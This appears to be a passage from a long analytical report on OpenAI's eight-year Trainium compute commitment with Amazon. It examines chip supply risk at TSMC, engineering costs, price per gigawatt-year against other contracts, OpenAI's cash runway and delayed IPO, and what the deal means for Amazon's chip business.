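OpenAI has the most control over Jalapeño, which it designed with Broadcom and can place with different data center partners. *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, named Microsoft as one of them. OpenAI would still depend on Broadcom for part of the design, and replacing a design partner can take years.

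### The same factories

Changing vendors does little to reduce OpenAI's dependence on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Broadcom design chips or help design them, but they rely on TSMC to make the advanced processors. TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs, Trainium3 and Cerebras's wafer-sized processors. It will also manufacture Jalapeño, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026).

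Making an accelerator takes several steps, and a shortage at any of them can hold up the finished product:

- TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Trainium3 uses its 3-nanometer process, one of the most advanced in volume production.
- A memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it in large quantities for these chips.
- A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory on a base with thousands of very fine connections. TSMC does much of this work too.
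- The finished package sits on a substrate, a small and complex circuit board. Broadcom expects a plant in Singapore to ease its own substrate shortage in its 2027 fiscal year.

Cerebras avoids the HBM bottleneck because its processor keeps data in on-chip memory. It still needs TSMC, and its 0.75 gigawatts are a small part of OpenAI's supply.

A hypothetical example shows how much a second chip vendor can help when every vendor depends on TSMC. Suppose each vendor has a 5 percent chance in a given year of a serious problem of its own, such as a design flaw, and TSMC has a 3 percent chance of a stoppage that affects them all. A company with one vendor then has about a 7.9 percent chance of losing its entire supply of new chips. A second vendor lowers that to about 3.2 percent. A third lowers it only to 3.0 percent, and more vendors would barely reduce it further, because almost all the remaining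 risk is at TSMC.

In the extreme case of a war or a major earthquake in Taiwan, OpenAI could keep using the chips it already had, but Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Broadcom would all struggle to deliver more.

An ordinary shortage is more likely, and Trainium helps more with that. When TSMC can't make enough chips for everyone, it gives each chip designer an allocation. OpenAI can draw on Amazon's allocation as well as Nvidia's, so it may get more chips even if TSMC's total output stays the same. Trainium3 may also use scarce memory more efficiently, because in SemiAnalysis's test it roughly matched the GB300 with half the HBM.

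### Amazon's trouble securing its next chip

That help depends on Amazon getting a large enough allocation. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chipmaking, has said it is difficult to secure enough supply for the next Trainium chip, according to Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026). The main constraint is TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity. This account is third-hand, since Voltgrid News took it from the research firm TrendForce, which was summarizing a Bloomberg article. But it is plausible, because Nvidia also needs TSMC's most advanced processes and buys far more chips than Amazon does.

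The next chip is presumably Trainium4, which OpenAI's commitment covers. If it is late or scarce, Amazon could give OpenAI more Trainium3, but OpenAI would get less computing from the same power. Anthropic could also compete for the same chips, and nothing public shows which customer Amazon would supply first in a shortage.

OpenAI may be looking for a second manufacturer for its own chip. In September the head of its Korean office, Harrison Kim, referred to "joint production and research" with Samsung on next-generation chips but didn't elaborate. Ehsan pointed out that Samsung could be making memory, manufacturing the processor or helping with the design. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* took the remark as a hint that OpenAI might use both Samsung and TSMC.

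Manufacturing chips at Samsung would give OpenAI some protection that Trainium doesn't. But Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry*, reported that Samsung's chip factories are running out of capacity too. Samsung is also one of the three large HBM makers, so OpenAI would depend more on a company it already needs for memory.

### What several chip types cost in engineering

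OpenAI could soon be running its models on Nvidia, AMD, Trainium, Jalapeño and Cerebras hardware. Running three models on all five would mean tuning and testing 15 combinations, and each new generation of chips would add more. Trainium4 should be much better than Trainium3 at 4-bit arithmetic, so the best way to serve a model on one may work poorly on the other.

OpenAI's models also have to give equally good answers on every kind of chip. Accelerators differ in how they round and add numbers, and a small difference can change which token a model picks. Most such changes are harmless, but they make real faults harder to spot. In September 2025 Anthropic, which serves its models on Trainium, TPUs and GPUs, traced several weeks of worse answers partly to faults that affected only its TPU servers. A company that uses one kind of chip has fewer places to look for such faults.

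OpenAI would also need more spare capacity if it tied each model to one kind of chip to avoid the work of supporting them all. Suppose it divides 8 gigawatts equally among four kinds of chip, and demand on each varies by about 10 percent around its average. To cover swings of twice that size, each group needs 20 percent spare, or 1.6 gigawatts in total. If any request could run on any chip, and the swings were independent, they would partly cancel out. The combined variation would be 10 ÷ √4, or 5 percent, and OpenAI would need only 0.8 gigawatts spare. The actual saving would be smaller because real demand tends to rise everywhere at the same hours.

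Amazon is paying for some of the engineering. It has made PyTorch run on Trainium and built a tool that gives programmers fine control over the chip's operations and memory, Voltgrid News reported. In November Amazon agreed to buy technology from Decart and hire the team behind it, to improve Trainium's performance. Better tools reduce the work of getting a model running, but OpenAI still has to check its own models and decide where to send each request.

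### Which work moves most easily

The easiest jobs to move from Nvidia chips to Trainium are those where nobody is waiting for an answer. OpenAI can use Trainium to generate practice problems for training, grade a model's answers or run safety tests overnight. Trainium3 is slow to produce the first token of a response, but that matters little for these jobs, and OpenAI can rerun any that fail.

Serving a popular model to customers is harder because the service has to be fast and reliable, but tuning it for Trainium benefits a huge number of requests. Agents sold through Bedrock are an obvious choice for Trainium, since they run in AWS anyway.

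Reinforcement learning rollouts are also inference, but they are harder to separate from training. The model changes throughout training, so the system has to keep sending new weights to the chips that generate the rollouts. If those chips calculate slightly different probabilities from the training chips, the model may learn from errors caused by the hardware. OpenAI would need to correct for the difference or keep it very small.

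Training a large new model from scratch is the hardest production job to move off Nvidia, since a subtle fault can waste much of the run. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia GB200 systems at its site in Abilene, Texas, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. The 2 gigawatts of Nvidia Vera Rubin capacity for training suggests that OpenAI plans to stay with Nvidia for this work. Early research may be even harder to move because it relies most on mature software.

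Trainium therefore suits inference, where OpenAI will have the most alternatives. Jalapeño is also an inference chip, and OpenAI designed it for its own models. Tan says it can run leading models at half the cost of a GPU, though Broadcom has an interest in that claim. If he is right, Trainium may be competing more with OpenAI's own chip than with Nvidia's by 2028.

### A real second source or a modest addition

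OpenAI has to prepare each model for Trainium, and for now can get it only from Amazon. This differs from a second source in electronics, which traditionally meant another company making the same part, so that a buyer could switch without redesigning anything.

There is a fairly good case that Trainium is a second source in a looser sense. It accounts for about 40 percent of OpenAI's firmer capacity outside Nvidia, more than AMD, Cerebras or OpenAI's own chip. It would also be about a quarter of the new inference capacity in the firmer count if OpenAI uses all of it, and AMD's first gigawatt, for inference. Anthropic already relies on Trainium to serve paying customers. EconoTimes cited estimates that Nvidia has 81 to 90 percent of the accelerator market, so with a 61 percent Nvidia share, OpenAI would depend on Nvidia less than most buyers do.

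The commitment would be most useful if Nvidia had a problem that its rivals didn't share. If half of the 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity arrived a year late, OpenAI would be 2.5 gigawatts short. A complete Trainium build-out could replace up to 2 gigawatts of that, although mostly for inference. In 2027, perhaps half a gigawatt of Trainium capacity would be running, enough to cover only a fifth of the gap.

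Those who see the Trainium deal as a modest addition can point to the 20-year lease OpenAI agreed to in Ohio six months later. At least the first 4.25 gigawatts there will use only Nvidia chips, and Nvidia may extend the arrangement to the other 3.75. Nvidia expects OpenAI to replace the chips several times over the life of the site, and each upgrade would be another sale for Nvidia.

OpenAI accepted that restriction in return for Nvidia's financial backing. Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the lease and power payments because, it said, leading AI labs are often growing faster than their credit can support. Deutscher cited a report that Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI left and SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss. OpenAI therefore relies on Nvidia's credit as well as its chips, and the Trainium contract does not reduce that reliance in Ohio.

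Trainium gives OpenAI a useful second source of chips for inference and adds modestly to its total computing capacity. It does not yet give OpenAI an alternative to Nvidia for training its largest models, and a stoppage at TSMC would interrupt deliveries of both Amazon's and Nvidia's chips.

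## What OpenAI pays and whether it can afford it

A year's use of one gigawatt of Trainium will cost OpenAI about $7.7 billion if Amazon adds the capacity evenly over three years and the whole $100 billion pays for Trainium. That is probably less than a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips would cost, but the public figures aren't enough to work out how much less. OpenAI has enough cash to cover the bill for about the next two years. After that, it will need to grow much faster than it did in October and November, or raise a lot more money from investors and lenders.

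### The price of a gigawatt-year

OpenAI's average payment of $12.5 billion a year for 2 gigawatts works out to $6.25 billion per gigawatt per year. This assumes that OpenAI has all 2 gigawatts from the first day, but the capacity only starts arriving in 2027.

A gradual build-up raises the price, because the same money buys less use. Suppose the capacity rises evenly from zero to 2 gigawatts over three years and then stays there for five:

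- During the build-up OpenAI has 1 gigawatt on average, which makes 3 gigawatt-years.
- The five years at full capacity add 10 gigawatt-years.
- $100 billion ÷ 13 gigawatt-years is about $7.7 billion each.

If the eight years started when the companies signed in February 2026, OpenAI gets almost no Trainium capacity in the first year. Capacity then grows over three years and stays at its full level for the last four, for a total of 11 gigawatt-years at $9.1 billion each.

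The larger uncertainty is how much of the $100 billion pays for Trainium, because the expansion may also cover Nvidia GPUs, storage and other services. The table shows the price per gigawatt-year under different assumptions:

| Capacity over the contract | All $100 billion is for Trainium | Three quarters | Half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 GW from the first day (16 gigawatt-years) | $6.25 billion | $4.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
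| Three-year build-up (13) | $7.7 billion | $5.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| One-year wait, then the build-up (11) | $9.1 billion | $6.8 billion | $4.5 billion |

The comparisons below use $7.7 billion, which is more likely too high than too low because a customer this large usually also needs storage and ordinary processors.

The payment schedule is private too. If OpenAI pays as the capacity arrives, and the build-up runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2029, it will owe about $2.6 billion in 2027, $7.7 billion in 2028, $12.8 billion in 2029 and $15.4 billion a year from 2030.

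### Other contracts and the cost of building

OpenAI appears to pay Oracle far more per gigawatt than it pays Amazon for Trainium. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, using 4.5 gigawatts. If all of that capacity were available for the full five years, the price would be $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year. Trainium, at $7.7 billion, would be 42 percent cheaper.

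Part of that gap comes from comparing an eight-year average with a five-year one. Accelerators rent for less as they age, so the eight-year average will be lower even for identical hardware. By 2034 OpenAI could be using some Trainium3 chips that are seven years old.

OpenAI's earlier $38 billion contract with AWS should be a better comparison, because it has the same seller and runs for seven years, but OpenAI described its size only as "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs. If the contract covers 400,000 GPUs at 2.1 kilowatts each, the price would be $6.5 billion per gigawatt-year. Amazon would then be renting out each GPU for about $1.55 an hour, well below the $2.31 that SemiAnalysis estimates a GB300 costs to own and run. At $2.31 an hour, the contract would cover about 270,000 GPUs, and the price would be $9.6 billion per gigawatt-year.

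Anthropic also rents Trainium chips from Amazon, and its listing documents give a firm minimum payment. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, put it at $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Amazon put the capacity at up to 5 gigawatts. Spread over all 5 gigawatts for ten years, the minimum payment comes to $2.2 billion per gigawatt-year, but Anthropic may pay more or use less capacity. If it paid the minimum and used 1 gigawatt throughout, the price would be $11 billion per gigawatt-year. Anthropic expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. The payment also covers tens of millions of cores of Amazon's Graviton CPUs, according to Futurum Group's *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore be paying the same price for Trainium or quite different ones.

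| Contract or estimate | Basis | Per gigawatt-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and AWS, Trainium | $100 billion, 8 years, 2 GW after a three-year build-up | $7.7 billion |
| OpenAI and AWS, Nvidia | $38 billion, 7 years, 270,000 to 400,000 GPUs | $6.5 to $9.6 billion |
| OpenAI and Oracle | $300 billion, about 5 years, 4.5 GW | $13.3 billion |
| Anthropic and AWS, mostly Trainium | At least $110 billion, 10 years, 1 to 5 GW | $2.2 to $11 billion |
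| Owning and running GB300s | $2.31 an hour per chip, 2.1 kilowatts each | $9.6 billion |

Construction costs give another check. In August 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors that a gigawatt of AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. Spread over five years, that $35 billion comes to $7 billion a year. The other $15 billion to $25 billion adds roughly $1 billion a year if what it buys lasts 20 years, and electricity adds $0.7 billion. The total is $8.7 billion a year before interest, staff and profit, which is close to the estimate based on SemiAnalysis's figures. Huang's numbers are more than a year old, and a gigawatt of Vera Rubin may well cost more.

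The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on what Trainium can cost Amazon. Of the $7.7 billion a year per gigawatt, Amazon has about $6 billion left after electricity and buildings. If OpenAI's capacity breaks even in a little under three years, the average Jassy gave, Amazon can spend at most about $18 billion per gigawatt on servers and networking, roughly half of what Nvidia charges. The equipment could cost more if Amazon accepts a slower return from a customer this large.

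A gigawatt of one chip may do more work than a gigawatt of another, so a lower price per gigawatt doesn't prove that OpenAI gets a discount on computing. At $7.7 billion against $9.6 billion, Trainium would have to do at least 80 percent as much work per watt as the GB300 to be cheaper for the same work. Trainium3 probably does, judging by SemiAnalysis's test. It would have to do more work per watt to compete with Vera Rubin, for which no contract price is public. Still, OpenAI is unlikely to have accepted a bad price to get Amazon's investment, since even the highest figure for Trainium, $9.1 billion, is below the estimated cost of owning GB300s.

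### What electricity adds

US industrial customers paid an average of about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. At that rate, running a gigawatt at full power all year costs about $0.7 billion, which is 9 percent of a $7.7 billion price or 11 percent of a $6.25 billion price. If Amazon paid 12 cents, electricity would be only 14 percent of the $7.7 billion price.

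Most of what OpenAI pays therefore goes toward the equipment. A cheaper chip can save OpenAI more than an energy-efficient one, provided Amazon can get enough power. The companies haven't said whether OpenAI will pay more if Amazon's electricity costs rise.

### The bill beside OpenAI's income

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. It spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The average annual payment for the AWS expansion would have taken almost all of its 2025 revenue.

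OpenAI has grown a lot since then. It expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). In July, it forecast revenue of $350 billion for 2030, according to Stan.

| OpenAI's revenue | Amount | $12.5 billion as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | 96% |
| 2026, forecast | $35 billion | 36% |
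| Run rate, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | 25% |
| 2027, forecast | $105 billion | 12% |
| 2030, forecast | $350 billion | 4% |

The forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 looks ambitious. OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue multiplied up to a full year, passed $40 billion in August, about double the figure at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). By the end of November it was roughly $50 billion, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that it had barely moved in two months and was about 20 percent below OpenAI's target. To meet the forecast from a December run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would have to grow by about 11 percent a month throughout 2027. It grew faster than that between the second and third quarters, when revenue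 rose 50 percent, but it would have to keep up nearly that pace for four quarters in a row.

The run rate is also uncertain. OpenAI calculates it by adding a yearly projection of customers' usage to its income from subscriptions, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Quarterly revenue, a more reliable measure, was about $10 billion in the third quarter, and OpenAI expects nearly $13 billion in the fourth, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. Those figures are consistent with a run rate of about $50 billion.

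### How long the cash lasts

OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including share-based pay. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the company on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. 杨 reported that OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

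OpenAI still has a large reserve. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. 杨 put its cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September.

If OpenAI begins 2027 with $130 billion and burns $40 billion that year, it will have $90 billion left. Stan reported that in July OpenAI expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 through 2030, down from about $305 billion in May. Subtracting $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 through 2030, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI would run out of cash around the middle of 2029 unless it raised more. By then Amazon would have installed most of the Trainium capacity, and OpenAI's annual bill for it would be close to its peak.

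This estimate is rough because the July forecast may not include the faster spending that followed. The estimate also assumes OpenAI can spend all $130 billion.

Trainium is a small part of what OpenAI has to finance. If OpenAI pays Amazon as the capacity arrives, it will spend about $38 billion on Trainium by the end of 2030, or 4.5 percent of the $856 billion it expects to spend on computing and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030.

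OpenAI's total plan requires nearly everything to go right. If revenue grew at a steady rate between the forecasts for 2027 and 2030, OpenAI would take in about $880 billion over the five years. Computing and infrastructure would cost 97 percent of that, leaving very little for staff, marketing and Microsoft's share of revenue. Stan explained that OpenAI can plan on burning less cash than these figures imply because partners are financing much of the construction. Those partners will expect OpenAI to repay them through rent, much of it after 2030.

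### The delayed listing

Selling shares to the public would be the most obvious way to fill the gap. When OpenAI announced its confidential IPO filing in June, it wrote that it had "not decided on timing yet" and that some of its plans would be easier as a private company (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

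Raising money privately has become harder. OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after lowering both figures. Dina reported that OpenAI had given investors more time, and that two of them thought it might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion. The large rating agencies haven't given OpenAI a credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive.

A stock market listing could raise a lot of money even at a disappointing price. Selling 5 percent of the company at a valuation of $1 trillion would bring in $50 billion, which is as much as Amazon invested and enough to pay for four years of the AWS expansion at its average annual cost. But it would pay for less than four months of the total computing plan, which averages $171 billion a year.

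OpenAI is already managing itself with its planned IPO in mind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that on 3 December Brockman told staff to put near-term revenue ahead of measures such as weekly users, and to plan around six months because "two years is an eternity in AI". The AWS expansion, by comparison, lasts eight years.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

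AI companies promise to pay for computing years ahead, with little commitment from most of their customers. Anthropic has described this problem in more detail than OpenAI because it went public in November. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's contracts often let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while the company owes much of its computing bill regardless. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use.

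OpenAI faces a similar risk. Kitson reported that most of its revenue now comes from business customers, and people who subscribe to ChatGPT by the month can cancel at any time. It may be especially easy for the customers Trainium is meant to serve to leave, because they use OpenAI's models through Bedrock, which also offers Anthropic's models on the same bill.

Because OpenAI's bill would be fixed, a fall in revenue would cause a larger percentage fall in the money left after paying it. At full capacity OpenAI would pay about $15.4 billion a year for Trainium. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned about two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. If OpenAI did equally well, the capacity would bring in $30.8 billion a year and leave $15.4 billion for everything else. If competition then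 forced OpenAI to cut prices by 40 percent and usage didn't rise, revenue would fall to $18.5 billion. OpenAI would have $3.1 billion left after paying Amazon, 80 percent less than before the price cut.

Margins like Anthropic's can shrink even while sales are growing quickly. Sean reported that Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter while its computing and infrastructure costs rose 77 percent. It earned about $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing.

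OpenAI tried to ease this mismatch by selling through AWS, where large companies have already committed to spend money. But those commitments are to Amazon, and the companies can spend the money on other services.

### Whether demand still exceeds capacity

Supporters of the spending reply that AI companies have so far had too little computing. In April Anthropic wrote that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that the growth had made its service less reliable at busy times. It has since agreed to buy more computing, including up to $120.5 billion worth from SpaceX through 2029.

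OpenAI's record supports this reply fairly well. At the end of 2025, its revenue run rate was about $20 billion and it had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, so each gigawatt supported about $10.5 billion of revenue a year. That is more than the $7.7 billion a gigawatt-year of Trainium would cost, even though OpenAI used some of its computing for research and training, which bring in no money directly. To cover the full $15.4 billion bill, OpenAI would need to raise its current revenue by about 31 percent over the next three years, and it has grown by more than that in a single quarter.

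The evidence from the last two months suggests the opposite. Landymore reported that people inside OpenAI attributed the flat revenue to customers not increasing their spending and to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. More chips wouldn't have fixed either problem. In early December, The Information also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which would be unlikely in a general shortage. In October, however, Amazon was still renting out its capacity almost as fast as it installed it.

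The autumn figures cover only two months, and OpenAI says its revenue run rate from businesses doubled in the third quarter. A better model could also bring customers back within weeks. But the figures show that OpenAI can stop growing while its rivals continue to grow, and it has to be able to keep paying for a contract this long through several such periods.

### Delaying, reducing or reselling capacity

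OpenAI and Amazon have published no terms that would let OpenAI postpone the capacity, take less of it or pass it on to another company. Anthropic's contracts show how much such terms can vary:

- With Amazon, Anthropic has to make up the difference if it spends less than the minimum. It can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.
- With Microsoft, it can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.
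- With SpaceX, either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital, which was describing a contract worth $1.25 billion a month.

The Amazon contract is the best guide to OpenAI's, because Amazon signed it only two months later for the same chips. Judging by it, OpenAI probably owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI may have got better terms, since Amazon badly wanted OpenAI's models for Bedrock. Amazon's obligations on chip performance could also let OpenAI pay less if Trainium4 underperforms.

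Sean pointed out that cloud companies earn the promised money only as they deliver working capacity. If OpenAI's contract works that way, a delay at Amazon would give OpenAI more time to pay, but it would also leave OpenAI with fewer computers to earn the money with.

Reselling is less promising because cloud contracts often forbid customers from renting capacity to others without permission, and Amazon would have little reason to let OpenAI compete with it for Trainium customers. More realistically, Amazon could take back capacity that OpenAI doesn't need and rent it to someone else.

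If OpenAI ran short of money, it would probably try to renegotiate before it stopped paying. It could also cut hiring, marketing and research projects before computing, which it needs to sell anything. Large AI agreements have been easy to change when both sides want to. OpenAI and Microsoft amended theirs twice in six months, and Nvidia's planned investment of up to $100 billion shrank to $30 billion.

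Amazon installs the chips in stages, so if OpenAI failed to pay, Amazon could stop or redirect later deliveries and would lose less than the full $100 billion. Its exposure would be greatest just after it installed the last chips, when it would have the most spending left to recover. On the three-year schedule, that would be around the end of 2029, only months after OpenAI's present cash might run out.

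## What the commitment does for Amazon's chip business

Amazon takes that risk partly because a large order from OpenAI helps it build its chip business. That business already brings in more than $25 billion a year at its current pace, none of it from OpenAI's 2 gigawatts, which start arriving in 2027. The commitment gives Amazon a second leading AI company as a Trainium customer. It also makes OpenAI the source of nearly a quarter of AWS's contracted revenue, while Amazon is spending more on construction and equipment than its operations earn in cash.

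### Why a cloud company designs its own chips

A cloud company with its own accelerator keeps the profit it would otherwise pay Nvidia. By the last section's rough estimates, equipping a gigawatt of data center costs about $35 billion with Nvidia's chips and about $18 billion with Trainium, a difference of $17 billion. If Amazon installed 2 gigawatts of Trainium each year, it would save $34 billion annually, which fits Jassy's forecast of "tens of billions". The real saving is smaller if a gigawatt of Trainium does less work than a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips, and Amazon passes part of it on to customers through lower rent.

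Amazon reported operating income of $17.8 billion on AWS sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 39 percent. Jassy expects inference on Trainium to have a margin several percentage points higher than inference on other companies' chips. A gain of three to five points on all of AWS's present sales would be worth $5.5 billion to $9.2 billion a year.

Designing the chip also gives Amazon more control over supply. Nvidia decides how many GPUs each cloud company gets in a shortage, but Amazon can allocate its own chips as it chooses, within the limits of what TSMC can make. Amazon can also undercut its rivals. Xie and colleagues quote the motto of its founder, Jeff Bezos, "your margin is my opportunity," and see an opening for Amazon in the "huge markups" of its chip competitors.

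AWS gets a cost advantage from its data centers as well as its chip. Jassy said on the October results call that AWS owns most of its data centers or leases them for long periods. He estimated that using smaller specialist clouds instead would lower the operating margin by about 35 percentage points, Millward reported.

The disadvantage of designing its own chips is that Amazon has to pay for the design of each generation however many chips it uses. If a generation cost $2 billion to develop, for example, the design would add $4,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 500,000, but $1,000 in a run of 2 million. OpenAI's order helps even if Amazon earns little on it, because it spreads the design cost of Trainium3 and Trainium4 over more chips. It also gives Amazon a reason to order more from TSMC and the memory makers.

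### From Annapurna Labs to Trainium3

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli startup, in 2015 for a reported $350 million. Annapurna's early work for AWS was on Nitro, a set of cards and chips that take over a server's networking, storage and security tasks, so that AWS can rent out more of the main processor. Graviton followed in 2018 and Inferentia, Amazon's first AI accelerator, in 2019. Customers could rent the first Trainium from 2022.

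Peter DeSantis, the head of Amazon's chipmaking, told a conference in September that each of these chips began with a problem AWS's customers had. In its account of the talk, Amazon (2026) wrote that it designs chips using data from real workloads, its own and its customers', rather than benchmarks. This account flatters Amazon, but it explains why one very large customer can matter so much to a chip's development.

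For Trainium2, which became generally available in December 2024, that customer was Anthropic. In October 2025 Amazon said that nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Project Rainier, a group of data centers it had built for Anthropic, and that Anthropic would be using more than a million by the end of the year. AWS had installed about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early February 2026. If Anthropic was using more than a million of them by then, its share was at least 70 percent.

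In December 2025, Amazon launched Trainium3 and moved Annapurna out of AWS into a group under DeSantis, who reports to Jassy. Xie and colleagues take the move to mean that Annapurna now has its own profit and loss account, and so has a reason to look for buyers besides AWS.

AWS received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to March 2026, and Amazon counted more than half of them as Trainium.

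### Revenue, commitments and a hypothetical $50 billion

Amazon has used three very different numbers for the size of its chip business in 2026. One is a run rate based on revenue already earned, another is the value of signed contracts, and the third is what it might earn if it sold chips instead of renting them out.

The run rate has grown quickly, though less smoothly than Amazon's announcements suggest:

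| Results for | Chip run rate | What it includes | AWS run rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over $10 billion | Trainium and Graviton | $142 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro | $150 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Over $25 billion | "Chips business" | $169 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $25 billion | "Custom-chip business" | $184 billion |

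The apparent doubling between the first two rows is partly due to a change of definition. Amazon's February figure of over $10 billion counted only Trainium and Graviton, and by April it had added Nitro. Customers don't rent Nitro separately, so Amazon presumably decides how much of a server's price to credit to it.

The last row is also odd. In July, Amazon (2026) reported that its chip business was growing by triple-digit percentages, or at least doubling every year. At that rate, it would grow by about 19 percent in a quarter, from $25 billion to nearly $30 billion, but EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) still gave $25 billion after the October results. Amazon may have repeated its July figure, or growth could have slowed because Trainium3 was close to sold out.

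Amazon doesn't publish Trainium's share of the total, but another figure puts a limit on it. Jassy's shareholder letter put AWS's whole AI business at a run rate of over $15 billion in the first quarter, when the chip business was at over $20 billion. If Amazon counts Trainium rentals as AI revenue, roughly $5 billion or more of the chip figure came from Graviton and Nitro. The true amount must be much larger, since the AI figure also includes revenue from renting out Nvidia's GPUs. Demand for Graviton is so high that two large customers each asked for all of its 2026 capacity, and Amazon had to turn them down.

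According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Amazon had more than $225 billion of revenue commitments for Trainium in April. Amazon will book this revenue over many years, as it delivers the computing. Spread evenly over eight to ten years, $225 billion is $22 billion to $28 billion a year, so Trainium alone would bring in about as much as all of Amazon's chips do now.

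In October Amazon reported that commitments for Trainium and for Graviton had each grown more than 20-fold in a year. If Trainium commitments were still around $225 billion, they would have been about $11 billion a year earlier. Two contracts could account for most of that growth. Amazon also said that customers using its chips had saved over $2 billion in the third quarter, an estimate that depends on what it assumes they would otherwise have paid.

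The third number calls for the most caution. Jassy wrote in April that the chip business would have a run rate of about $50 billion if it were a separate company selling the chips it made this year to AWS and others. This is higher than the actual run rate mainly because a seller books the whole price at once. Suppose a server sells for $1 million or rents for $350,000 a year. The sale brings in almost three times as much revenue in the first year, although five years of rent come to $1.75 million. The gap is widest when production is growing quickly, as it is now.

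The $50 billion estimate includes sales to AWS, but Amazon can count only sales to outside customers as revenue. According to Voltgrid News, Bloomberg extended the estimate to $100 billion a year by late 2027, assuming the business keeps doubling.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the smaller customers

OpenAI's $100 billion expansion and Anthropic's April contract, which Amazon announced at more than $100 billion, come to at least $200 billion. That would be 89 percent of the $225 billion in Trainium commitments if both were entirely for Trainium. They aren't quite, since Anthropic's contract also covers Graviton processors and OpenAI's may cover Nvidia GPUs and other services. The table keeps Anthropic at $100 billion and varies the amount of OpenAI's expansion that Amazon counts:

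| Part of OpenAI's $100 billion that is for Trainium | OpenAI and Anthropic together | Left for everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | $200 billion | $25 billion (11%) |
| Three quarters | $175 billion | $50 billion (22%) |
| Half | $150 billion | $75 billion (33%) |

Even $25 billion is a lot for the smaller customers Amazon has named. Jassy's letter mentions other large agreements that Amazon had completed but not announced, so Amazon may have a third big Trainium customer it hasn't named. Anthropic may also have had earlier commitments.

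Anthropic's contract is for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, and OpenAI's is for about 2. Anthropic also expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, before OpenAI's capacity starts to arrive, so it will probably remain the largest user of Trainium for several years.

Some of Amazon's other demand for Trainium also comes from Anthropic's models. Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium, and Claude is one of the main reasons customers use Bedrock. Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) found that AWS's operating margin rose by 2.13 percentage points in one quarter early in the year, mainly because customers spent more on Claude through Bedrock. If businesses lost interest in Claude, Amazon could lose Trainium demand from both Anthropic and Bedrock's customers.

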